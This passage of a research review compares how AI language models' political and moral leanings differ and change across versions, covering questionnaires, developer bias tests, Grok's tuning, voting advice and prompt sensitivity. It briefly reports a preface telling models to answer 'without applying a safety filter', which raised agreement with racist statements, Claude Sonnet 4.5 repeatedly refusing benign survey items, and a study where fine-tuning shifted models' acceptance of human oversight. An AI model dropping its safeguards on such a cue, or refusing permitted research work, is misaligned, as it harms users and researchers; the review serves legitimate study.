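A = w₁(s₁ − 10) + w₂(s₂ − 10) + … + w₁₀(s₁₀ − 10)

where sᵢ is the rating for trait i and wᵢ is its weight, positive for liberal traits and negative for conservative ones. The sizes of the weights add up to ten, so A runs from -100 (fully right) to +100 (fully left). This is the reverse of the Political Compass Test, where left is negative.

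Seven of the eight models scored on the left, from 24.79 for Claude to 38.64 for Llama. Grok 4.1 averaged -7.81, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.27). Elsewhere the paper gives Grok's score as -17.84 and as -22.7, so its position to the right of the other seven is much more certain than its exact score.

However, a deliberately balanced reply scored 15.5 points to the left, not zero, when Khetan and Khetan gave it to the judges. Measured from that score, the seven models lean left by about 9 to 23 points instead of 25 to 39. The choice of traits contributes to this offset. "Nuanced pragmatism", a tendency to weigh competing values, counts as liberal, and "moral certainty" counts as conservative. A model therefore scores further left for weighing both sides of a question, whatever it concludes, and further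 right for being blunt. In the results that put Grok at -17.84, these two traits account for 7.7 of its points to the right and 6.7 of Claude's 27.6 points to the left, so a good part of the gap between the two models is a difference in manner.

The lean also varies by issue. Claude opposed a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood, and none of the eight models supported teaching gender theory to elementary school pupils. The Claude model in this study was 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so its result doesn't show how Anthropic's latest versions lean.

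In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of model size, which can easily be mistaken for a difference between versions. They gave seven models with public weights the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, using 11 phrasings of the instruction that accompanies each statement. The models came from three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse), each in two or three sizes. In all three families, the larger models' answers were further to the libertarian left. The 8-billion-parameter Aya model's results in different languages were spread around the centre of the compass, with Turkish in the authoritarian-right quadrant. The 32-billion-parameter model's results were close together on the libertarian left in nearly all the languages. Slovenian, Turkish, Polish and Persian were the main exceptions to the pattern.

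A new version often differs from the old one in size as well, which complicates comparisons between them. If the pattern extends to commercial models, a larger successor should score further left, all else being equal, and GPT-4 would have scored to the right of GPT-3.5 despite its size. Conversely, a study that compares an old flagship with a new budget model could report a rightward shift that is only a difference in size. How far the pattern extends is uncertain, because the largest model that Gurgurov and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters and the leading companies do not publish the sizes of theirs. Small models may also score near the centre partly because they barely respond to the statements, as Debevc and colleagues suspected of the smallest Gemma 3.

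### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to be even-handed and publish tests of how well they have succeeded. These tests are the main evidence that developers deliberately change their models' politics, but neither company designed its tests to detect a move to the left or right.

OpenAI's test consists of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from emotionally charged liberal phrasing through neutral to emotionally charged conservative phrasing. On border policy, for example, one question speaks of "racist border militarization" and another of an invasion. A model acting as grader then looks for five kinds of bias:

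- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- declining a political question without a valid reason

The grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI reports that two GPT-5 models showed 30 percent less bias on this test than GPT-4o and o3. The older models already scored low, with worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, so the improvement is roughly 0.03 to 0.04 points. The grader was GPT-5 thinking, one of the two new models.

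The score measures the amount of bias but not its direction. If an older model echoes liberal and conservative users' slogans equally and its successor echoes neither, the bias score falls but the average position on a left-right scale stays the same. OpenAI does report that charged liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. If GPT-5 resists that pull better, as OpenAI reports, part of the improvement is probably fewer left-leaning answers, but the published figures do not show how much.

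Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how a model handles matching requests from opposing political sides, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay supporting Republican health policy and the other for one supporting Democratic health policy. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness.

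Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent and the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97, Grok 4 scored 96, GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 percent of individual judgments, compared with the 85 percent agreement Anthropic observed among human graders in a similar exercise.

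The even-handedness scores for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 are the closest thing to a published series for Claude, and they show almost no change. The two models also belong to different product lines, so they are not successive versions of one model. They differed more in how often they acknowledged opposing views, which Opus did in 46 percent of answers and Sonnet in 35 percent. Like OpenAI's measure, the even-handedness score doesn't measure which side a model favours. Llama 4's 66 percent means it treated the two sides unequally, and it would have received the same score whichever side it favoured.

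Anthropic has disclosed that since early 2024 it has rewarded its models during training for replies that fit a list of character traits, one of which is answering in a way that doesn't reveal whether the model is conservative or liberal. It has also put similar instructions in the system prompt of its Claude app.

Deliberate influence of this kind doesn't necessarily make models diverge. OpenAI and Anthropic have much the same goal of neutrality, so successful training would move their left-leaning models in the same direction. The only exceptions would be models whose developers want something other than neutrality.

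### The changes to Grok

The clearest exception is Grok, the model from Musk's AI company (xAI, and more recently SpaceXAI). Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that in July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the reply idiotic and promised a fix by morning. The next day, a new version answered the same question with low fertility rates.

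The New York Times asked the May and July 2025 versions of Grok the same political questions. The July version's answers were further to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The evidence for a deliberate political shift is stronger for Grok than for any other model, because the two versions answered the same questions only two months apart and the intention behind the change is documented.

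How the company made the change is less certain. Brookings considers fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) the most likely explanation, but an overnight correction could also come from a rewritten system prompt, with no new training. Grok's system prompts do deal with politics. Khetan and Khetan quote one that allows the model to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and pursue a "non-partisan viewpoint" instead.

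Brookings also compared several companies' models with their predecessors. Its researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test, using the same prompt wording as Rozado, and compared the results with those Rozado had published in 2024. Grok had moved noticeably to the right. The other mainstream chatbots had not become more conservative and still leaned left when they answered.

In 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sought to limit federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Every large American developer that wanted to sell to the government faced the same pressure. If that pressure had shifted their models, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama should have shifted in the same direction, but Brookings found no sign of this.

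The finding has weak points. Unlike Rozado, the Brookings researchers used a single phrasing, and they asked each question only three times and kept the most frequent answer. This difference in method could hide small shifts. Gemini refused to answer throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused repeatedly, so the claim that mainstream models did not shift rests on ChatGPT, Llama and the older Claude Sonnet 4. Grok's result also depends on the questionnaire. The same Grok came out as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz, which sorts Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

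Arya is an even clearer example. In the Brookings tests it was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both axes of the Political Compass Test, and the Pew quiz put it in the group furthest to the right. Yet in the Post's test, half the time it gave only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed the model between the tests. It's also possible that training a model to pick conservative options on a questionnaire has little effect on the arguments it makes when writing freely.

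### Voting advice from Grok and GPT

In October 2026 Grok and GPT gave opposite answers in a test of voting advice. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol about the 2026 US congressional and governors' races. The prompt, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, began "Who should I vote for" and required one name without hedging. It did not name the candidates, but both models could search the web.

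Convovo asked about each of the 479 races in the main sample three times. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports the counts below from Convovo's published data.

| Answers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Declined | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat in 97 percent and Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent. Many headlines didn't mention that these figures exclude all other answers. Both models declined more than a fifth of the time, so GPT recommended a Democrat in 75 percent of all its answers and Grok recommended a Republican in 66 percent.

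A preference for the local favourite does not explain the large gap between GPT's and Grok's picks. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, while Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

Training may not be the whole cause, at least for Grok. At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with web search off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and picked Democrats in the other three races. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, whereas Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds. With search on, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 percent of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action,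 a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23 percent.

The larger version of this check, covering all 479 races, gave a similar result. Grok declined all three times in 441 races and GPT in only 43. 林 notes, though, that these reruns changed two things at once, by removing the search tool and giving the models a list of names and parties. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 extra input tokens that Convovo could neither read nor remove. These may well be a hidden system prompt, in which case Grok's answers reflect its developer's instructions as well as its training and sources.

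OpenAI objected that the test used the developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT itself declines to give voting recommendations. This is a fair point about what most users see, but two companies' models still recommended opposite parties when given the same question in the same way.

### Leans, shifts and the missing comparisons

Most of this evidence concerns models' political positions, but the dispute is about whether those positions have changed between versions. Suppose one company's model goes from -6 to -5 on the economic axis of the political compass and another's goes from -2 to -1. Both still lean left, and they are still four points apart. Testing only the newer versions would show the left lean and the wide gap between companies, but not that both models had moved one point to the right.

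Combining results from different tests into a trend is misleading, as in the case of Grok. Grok 4 was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's evaluation. Grok 4.1 scored slightly to the right in role-play, Grok 4.3 gave slightly more left-only than right-only answers to the Post, and Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans by a wide margin. The four tests had different questions and scoring rules, and only the last is known to have used web search, so these results don't establish that Grok moved right, then left, then sharply right. If Convovo had asked Grok 4.3 in June, it might have recommended just as many Republicans as Grok 4.7, which might in turn have given the Post the same mixture of answers as Grok 4.3.

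Comparisons of successive versions on the same test are much scarcer for Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok than for GPT. The New York Times and Brookings each compared versions of Grok. Brookings provides the only finding for Llama, which is that it did not move right, and could not compare versions of Gemini because of refusals. Claude changed in how readily it answered. Sonnet 4 regularly chose an option and added context, while Sonnet 4.5 often refused despite several reminders and sometimes explained that it was picking an option arbitrarily because the researchers insisted. A left-right score calculated from Sonnet 4.5's few answers would not be comparable with Sonnet 4's score.

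*PoliticsBench* may contain another, unintended comparison of this kind. Khetan and Khetan describe two of its Qwen models as a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart, but one table labels the second "2507", which suggests that it is a July 2025 update of the first. The two scored 25.71 and 26.10, a negligible difference on a 200-point scale.

The same-test evidence therefore favours the view that companies differ, with Grok moving right and the others showing no clear change. But that evidence comes from few studies with few repetitions, and *Changing Tunes*, which used 36 weeks of data, found a small rightward drift in models from three companies. The Brookings researchers could easily have missed a drift that small.

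Even OpenAI's models may not have shifted consistently in one direction. A reader's comment under *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes Political Compass results in which GPT-5.6 is the furthest left of all models on both axes, while GPT-4o is among the most moderate. A comment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the leftward move after GPT-4o that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found in English, which runs against the trend that Aksoy and colleagues reported.

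## How moral judgments have changed between versions

Moral tests have so far not shown the kind of change, such as more concern for authority or loyalty, that might be expected if newer versions had moved to the right in general. In driving dilemmas, some models changed a great deal between versions, but in no common direction. In the main comparison based on moral foundations, newer models moved towards the pattern typical of American liberals.

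### Driving dilemmas across 52 models

The most detailed version-by-version record is *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024; published in PLOS ONE in 2025), which tested 52 models on dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine. It covers several versions each of GPT, Claude and Gemini, along with open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. These models are all at least two years old, so the study mainly records how models changed in 2023 and 2024.

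Each model judged between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas. The format came from an earlier study of four models, *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024). Each prompt describes two possible outcomes, Case 1 and Case 2, and the model must name the better one in a single word. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) quotes an example. In Case 1, a car drives on and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red light. In Case 2, it swerves into a concrete barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside.

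The choices produce nine effect scores (AMCEs). Six concern the potential victims: their number, age, social status, fitness and gender, and whether they are humans or pets. The other three concern the situation: whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve.

GPT-3.5's preference for sparing people who were obeying the law fell from 0.7 in the March 2023 version to about 0 in later versions, so whether a pedestrian had crossed on red no longer made a difference. GPT-4 barely changed between versions.

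Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed its preference between passengers and pedestrians from one version to the next. The earlier version scored -0.7, meaning it saved the passengers in about 85 percent of the dilemmas that set the two against each other. The later version scored +0.7 and saved the pedestrians about as often. Sampling error can't explain a change this large. About half of the dilemmas generated by this method set passengers against pedestrians, so a model that judged only 5,000 dilemmas in total would have a typical error of less than 0.02 on this score.

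Bin Ahmad and Takemoto also measured how far each model's scores were from those of the human Moral Machine participants. Across updates to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Haiku lines, one line moved closer to the human scores and the other moved further away. This distance doesn't indicate a model's politics, because a model can get closer to human answers by giving either more or less weight to the law, depending on where it started.

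Of the nine scores, the one on legality is closest to a political topic, because respect for rules is part of what moral foundations researchers call authority. If the legality score is read politically, GPT-3.5 moved left between versions, but Liu, Panwang and Gu found that later versions of GPT-3.5 scored further right on the Political Compass Test. The only finding the two studies share is that GPT-3.5 changed more than GPT-4. The difference in direction deserves little weight, though, because deciding whether a jaywalker should die is not the same as holding a view on law and order.

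### Whether the order of the cases could explain the reversal

A model that doesn't weigh the victims at all may favour whichever case comes first, or whichever comes second. In a balanced experiment this preference would cancel out, because each kind of victim would appear equally often in each position. Oh and Demberg ran Takemoto's generator for 50,000 dilemmas and found that it was not balanced. In every choice between passengers and pedestrians, the case that spared the passengers came in the same position. Swerving and driving on also had fixed positions. For the six scores that describe the victims, the split between positions was about 75 to 25. Legality was balanced, with nearly equal numbers of law-abiding and law-breaking pedestrians in each position.

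This makes it possible to work out what a model would score if it ignored the content. Suppose it picks Case 1 with probability q whatever the case says. Where a characteristic is wholly tied to position, its score is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

or the same number with a minus sign, depending on which group the first case spares. If q is 0.85, the score is 0.7 in one direction. If an update lowers q to 0.15, the score becomes 0.7 in the other direction. A switch from mostly choosing the first case to mostly choosing the second would therefore reproduce the reversal in Gemini 1.5 Flash exactly, with no change in how it values passengers.

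For a characteristic with a 75 to 25 split, the same reasoning gives q − 0.5, again with either sign. The table shows how far each score would move if q went from 0.85 to 0.15.

| Characteristic | How the generator placed it | Change in score from position alone |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers or pedestrians | Each always in the same case | 1.4 |
| Swerving or driving on | Each always in the same case | 1.4 |
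| Number, species, age, status, fitness, gender | About 75 to 25 | About 0.7 |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Balanced | About 0 |

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto followed the earlier method, so their dilemmas probably had the same imbalance. The score on passengers and pedestrians is one of the two most exposed to it. If position were the whole explanation, Gemini's other scores should swing too, by about 1.4 on swerving and about 0.7 on each of the six scores for the victims.

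The strength of such habits varies a lot between models. Oh and Demberg tested this on a rebalanced set of dilemmas, where a model with no preference for either position should choose each case about half the time. Two versions of OLMo, a small model with public weights, picked Case 2 in 99 and 96 percent of dilemmas. GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot picked Case 2 in 59 percent and Case 1 in 33 percent, and gave no valid answer in the rest. By the formula above, a preference as strong as GPT-4's could add or subtract about 0.3 on passengers and pedestrians. A much stronger habit would be needed to produce 0.7, and Gemini would have needed such a habit in each direction.

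Oh and Demberg did not test Gemini, but they swapped the two scenarios for several other models while keeping the labels in the usual order. After the swap, Mistral 7B changed which group it spared in 78 percent of dilemmas, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 19 percent. A commercial model like Gemini 1.5 Flash may well be closer to Llama's figure, in which case position would account for only part of the reversal. But the reversal is poor evidence that Gemini's values changed until someone repeats the comparison with balanced dilemmas.

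The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.7 on legality. This must reflect a response to the content of the dilemmas, because the generator balanced legality and a model that chose by position would score about zero. The later versions' scores near zero could mean that legality no longer affected their choices, or that the content as a whole affected them less. Oh and Demberg's results support the first explanation for the June 2023 snapshot, because it chose Case 1 in 46 percent of the balanced dilemmas and Case 2 in 49 percent, and it showed preferences on several characteristics.

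Balancing the dilemmas also changed many of the scores that Takemoto had published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The finding that GPT-4's scores changed little between snapshots is therefore more reliable than the scores themselves. If the snapshots shared a bias towards the second case, it would distort all their scores in the same way and leave the differences between them small.

### Moral foundations in newer and older models

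The clearest evidence on moral foundations comes from Kirgis, who tested 21 models from six companies with the Moral Foundations Vignettes. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a sample of Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was widest on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. Kirgis interprets these results as a liberal slant.

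To compare individual models, he plotted them on a chart using principal component analysis. This method takes each model's average ratings and finds the direction in which the models differ most, which becomes the horizontal axis. The direction with the next largest differences becomes the vertical axis. The horizontal axis mostly reflected loyalty, and the vertical axis separated models that emphasized sanctity from models that emphasized fairness and liberty. The chart also shows the average human rating as a point.

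Newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further from the human point on the chart than older and smaller ones. They gave less weight to loyalty and authority, and more to care, fairness and liberty. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a separate cluster on the side furthest from the others. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human point.

In Kirgis's data, OpenAI's later models moved towards the moral pattern that American liberals show. This is close to the opposite of the political result from Weber and colleagues, who found GPT-4 to the right of GPT-3.5 on the Political Compass Test. The comparison is loose, because Weber and colleagues tested the first GPT-4 snapshot and Kirgis tested later GPT-4 models. Still, Kirgis's results do not confirm a rightward shift.

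Kirgis set out to describe differences between models, which limits what he can show about versions. He included some successive versions, such as Grok 2 and Grok 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, and all of them rated the same scenes. But he reports a general tendency across the chart, not a tested difference for each pair, and a chart with two axes leaves out some of the variation between models. In his summary, he says the tendency holds for every provider, but in his discussion of the chart he says almost every one.

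Kirgis also treats size, capability and recency as roughly the same thing. GPT-4.5 is both newer and far more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so either difference could explain the distance between them. He may have measured the same effect of size that Gurgurov and colleagues found on the Political Compass Test.

Another difference is that OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 reason step by step before replying, while most of the older models on the list do not. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it had become more self-interested or more willing to comply with harmful requests. With reasoning on, the model's answers barely changed until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful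 share grew. A new version's scores may therefore change, or fail to change, only because the company turned on reasoning by default.

Other studies found less movement. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, used vignettes to examine whether the moral profiles of models on six platforms stay stable over time. They report mostly stable profiles, both within and between models, with a few exceptions.

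Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, also found that models closely resemble one another. They used GPT-4o to help write 1,079 everyday dilemmas, each with six possible actions representing six moral foundations. Models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families mostly chose the options based on care and fairness and rarely those based on loyalty or sanctity, although some preferences changed with the number of options. The dilemmas may explain part of this pattern, since care was well represented in 1,068 of them but loyalty in only 821. Still, if the major families share one moral profile, one company's updates are unlikely to have moved its models far from the others.

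Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations* (2026), in the journal *Technology in Society*, addresses changes between versions most directly. It tracks moral values across released versions of 14 models. This is the right kind of comparison because it examines models before and after an update instead of ranking currently available models.

Kaplan, who reviews the study along with several others on changes in deployed models, objects that none of them reports the smallest change it could reliably detect. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a small difference between two versions is real, or whether a version that seems unchanged has shifted by too little for the test to detect. Moral answers do vary without any update. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude repeated its earlier answers 97.5 to 98.8 percent of the time,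 and a GPT model did so 85.6 percent of the time.

Kaplan's results suggest that researchers should also report each moral value separately. In a preliminary run, he gave his models questions on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score did not change, but the scores for self-interest and acceptance of human oversight did. Similarly, the overall score on a moral questionnaire could stay the same if one version judged disloyalty more harshly than the last and unfairness more leniently.

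### When a moral change is also a political one

Since American conservatives weight the five foundations more evenly than liberals do, what carries political information is the gap between care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other:

G = (care + fairness) / 2 − (loyalty + authority + sanctity) / 3

Suppose a model version rates violations of care at 3.0 on average, fairness at 2.6, loyalty at 1.6, authority at 1.8 and sanctity at 2.0. The gap between the average of the first two and the average of the last three is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0. If the next version rates everything 0.3 points more harshly, it is stricter, but the gap is still 1.0, so there is no political change to report. If it instead rates only the last three 0.6 points more harshly, the gap falls to 0.4, which is a move towards the conservative pattern.

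Most people score lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity than on care and fairness, so the size of this gap in a single model version is less informative than it looks. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes a survey of 1,282 Norwegians in which the gap was 5 to 7 points, on scales from 6 to 36. A model with a similar gap may only be matching the average Norwegian. Kirgis therefore compared his models with human ratings, and a comparison of versions can use the earlier version as its baseline.

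Even a change in the gap is good evidence of a political shift only if the foundations within each group move together, as they do in people. In the Norwegian survey, care and fairness had a correlation of 0.61, and loyalty, authority and sanctity had correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 with one another. Correlations between the two groups were much weaker, from 0.08 to 0.37. How much a Norwegian cares about loyalty therefore predicts how much they care about authority fairly well, but not how much they care about fairness.

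Among Kirgis's models, only the loyalty, authority and sanctity foundations followed this pattern, so a rise in care alone is weak evidence that a model has moved left. Training against harmful output, which raises care, might also make a model judge indecency more harshly, which would count as conservative.

Loyalty fits a political interpretation better because it behaves as the theory predicts, but honesty training could also explain the result. Kirgis points out that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. In one of his scenes, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A model may judge this mildly because the employee is telling the truth, regardless of how it judges group loyalty in general. Concern for liberty is also ambiguous, since it is as typical of right-wing libertarians as of liberals.

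A moral score may not describe anything beyond the test that produced it. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarises a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both an abstract questionnaire about moral principles and a set of concrete vignettes. Questionnaire answers explained 17 to 38 percent of the variation in people's judgments of the vignettes, but only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in the models' judgments. A new version could therefore score higher on respect for authority in the questionnaire and still judge a disobedient teenager exactly as before. A change that appears in both tests is much stronger evidence of a moral shift, particularly if answers to political questions move the same way.

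A model's default moral answers can be placed politically by comparing them with the answers it gives when asked to play a role, such as a conservative. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) examine whether models' default answers are closer to one ideology than another, and how well the models represent ideologies when told to adopt them. Using this method on two versions of a model could show whether the newer one's default moral answers had moved towards those it gives as a conservative. However, the model's portrayal of the role might also change between versions, as it did when Weber and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play someone from each corner of the political compass.

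## How far the wording and layout of a test can move the score

A tendency to pick whichever case comes first could explain part of the apparent reversal in Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to driving dilemmas. Scores on political questionnaires also depend on the prompt as well as the model, so an apparent shift between versions may only reflect a difference in how they respond to one particular prompt.

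The early economic scores for GPT-3.5 make it plausible that the prompt affects the result. Hartmann and colleagues reported a score of about -7 and Rozado about -5, and *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* lists two other results of about -4 and -3. This four-point spread is more than three times the 1.19-point difference that Weber and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, the four studies did not all use the same snapshot of the model, so the prompts may not be the only cause. To isolate the effect of the prompt, researchers have to vary it while keeping the model fixed.

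### Three hundred ways to give one test

Debevc and colleagues varied the wording and layout of a test they gave to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They changed the language (14 options), the phrasing of the instruction (five options), whether a preface described the nature of the test, whether the question or the answer options came first, the letters or numbers that labelled the options, and the order of the options. When a model also played a political role, they varied the description of that role.

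With a role included, there are 134,400 possible combinations. The researchers drew 300 of them by Latin hypercube sampling, which makes every setting appear about equally often. Each language appeared about 21 times and each instruction about 60 times. They used each combination with all 62 statements, for a total of 18,600 questions for one model in one role.

Changing only the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The effect didn't depend in any simple way on how widely spoken a language is, since Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move the score about as much as French or German. A model playing a left libertarian stayed closer to the libertarian left than to the authoritarian right in every language, so the models didn't seem to have a separate set of politics for each one.

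Debevc and colleagues treat language as a source of measurement drift. *AI Bias*, a working paper on the ideology of language models, reports that the language of a question often matters more than the choice of model, and interprets this as a real difference in how models reproduce political content. Comparing two versions of a model does not require settling this disagreement if both are tested in the same language.

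A preface reminding the model that it was taking a political test also moved most runs slightly closer to the centre. Another preface told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a variant where models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, social scores were more authoritarian with this preface in all 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting, by 0.59 to 3.12 points.

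The individual answers suggest that the models became more compliant and that their politics changed little. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), the preface raised average agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.32 and with one about astrology by 1.20.

Few researchers would use such a preface, and the more ordinary changes had smaller effects. The language effect is between two fifths and two thirds of the economic shift that Weber and colleagues found. With 5,400 configurations per model, almost any real effect is statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative than the p-values. The models tested are much less capable than current commercial ones, which may be less sensitive to wording.

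### Option order and the four arrangements

A model that always picked the first option would score about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. No capable model does this, but a much weaker tendency to pick the first option would be enough to make it look as if the model had shifted between versions.

Suppose a successor to GPT-3.5 had exactly the same politics but took the first option on one statement in ten, whatever the statement said. Because the score is a plain sum, its expected coordinates would be a weighted average of GPT-3.5's coordinates and those of the habit:

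Economic: 0.9 × (-6.59) + 0.1 × 0 = -5.93

Social: 0.9 × (-6.07) + 0.1 × 4.36 = -5.03

The successor would appear to have moved 0.66 points to the right and 1.04 points towards the authoritarian end. These shifts equal more than half the economic shift and more than three quarters of the social shift that Weber and colleagues measured between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Debevc and colleagues remove this effect by averaging over four arrangements of the options and their letter labels. The table shows the answer a model would give in each arrangement if it always chose the first option, or always chose the option labelled A.

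| Arrangement | First option listed | Option labelled A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Options reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Letters reversed | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
| Both reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

Under either habit, the model strongly disagrees twice and strongly agrees twice. The two answers move each coordinate equally far in opposite directions, so the average is zero. Reversing the options alone would cancel both habits, but reversing the letters as well lets researchers tell whether a model follows position or letter.

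The four arrangements of the answer options can't remove a model's tendency to agree with any statement, because that tendency depends on what the options mean, not on where they appear. A model that strongly agreed with everything would score about -4.36 on the social axis in all four. If a new version were less agreeable than the old one, its social score could rise without any change in its politics.

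Weber and colleagues' answer counts make both explanations unlikely for GPT-4. Over all its runs, including those with an assigned role, GPT-4 chose "strongly disagree" 1 percent of the time and "strongly agree" 2 percent, so position cannot have led it to pick an outer option on one statement in ten. Both versions agreed, strongly or mildly, with 37 percent of the statements. These counts pool five role settings and could hide a difference in the default one, but they give no evidence that GPT-4 had become less likely to agree.

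### Why repeating a prompt is not enough

A questionnaire score varies for two reasons. With the prompt fixed, the model may answer differently from one run to the next, which Debevc and colleagues call response entropy. The average answer may also change when the prompt does, which is prompt sensitivity. If C is the coordinate and s the prompt, the law of total variance splits the variation exactly into these two parts:

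Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term is the average variance within a prompt, and the second is the variance of the averages between prompts. Suppose a model scores -6 or -4 with equal probability under one prompt, and -5 or -3 with equal probability under another. The variance within each prompt is 1, so the first term is 1. The averages are -5 and -4, so the second term is 0.25 and the total variance is 1.25.

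A researcher who repeats the first wording 100 times will get an average very close to -5, although the average over both wordings is -4.5. Repetition reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of wording.

Setting the temperature to zero eliminates most of the first term, but the model's uncertainty then shows up in the second. Suppose a model gives "strongly agree" a probability of 52 percent and "strongly disagree" 48 percent, and a trivial rewording swaps the two figures. On an average economic statement, these two answers are 1.11 points apart. If the researcher calculates the expected score from the probabilities, the rewording moves it by 4 percent of that distance, or 0.04 points. At temperature zero, the answer flips and the score moves by the full 1.11 points.

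When Debevc and colleagues recalculated the scores of their four largest models at temperatures from 0 to 2, total variation stayed roughly flat. As the temperature fell, less of it came from the spread of a model's own answers and more from small differences between prompts. The effect was much stronger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models. A study run at temperature zero may therefore produce identical results every time and still depend heavily on the exact wording of its prompts. A tiny change in the probabilities from one version to the next can flip an answer in the same way.

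Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, compared the effects of wording and software settings. They gave the test to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using ten phrasings of the instruction, such as "Choose one of the following options" and "What is your opinion on the following proposition". For each phrasing, they tried two values for each of three settings that control how the software picks words, including temperature.

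Temperature did not significantly change any model's average scores. This is compatible with Debevc and colleagues' results, because a setting can change how scores vary without changing their average. Phrasing significantly changed the economic scores of all four models, although when the researchers tested phrasing alone, only Gemma's social score changed significantly.

### Questions of opinion and questions of fact

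*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are equally sensitive to wording whatever the question, which would make the problem general to language models rather than a special weakness of political tests. It compares three sets of factual multiple-choice questions with three sets of questions about opinions and values, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, on four families of models.

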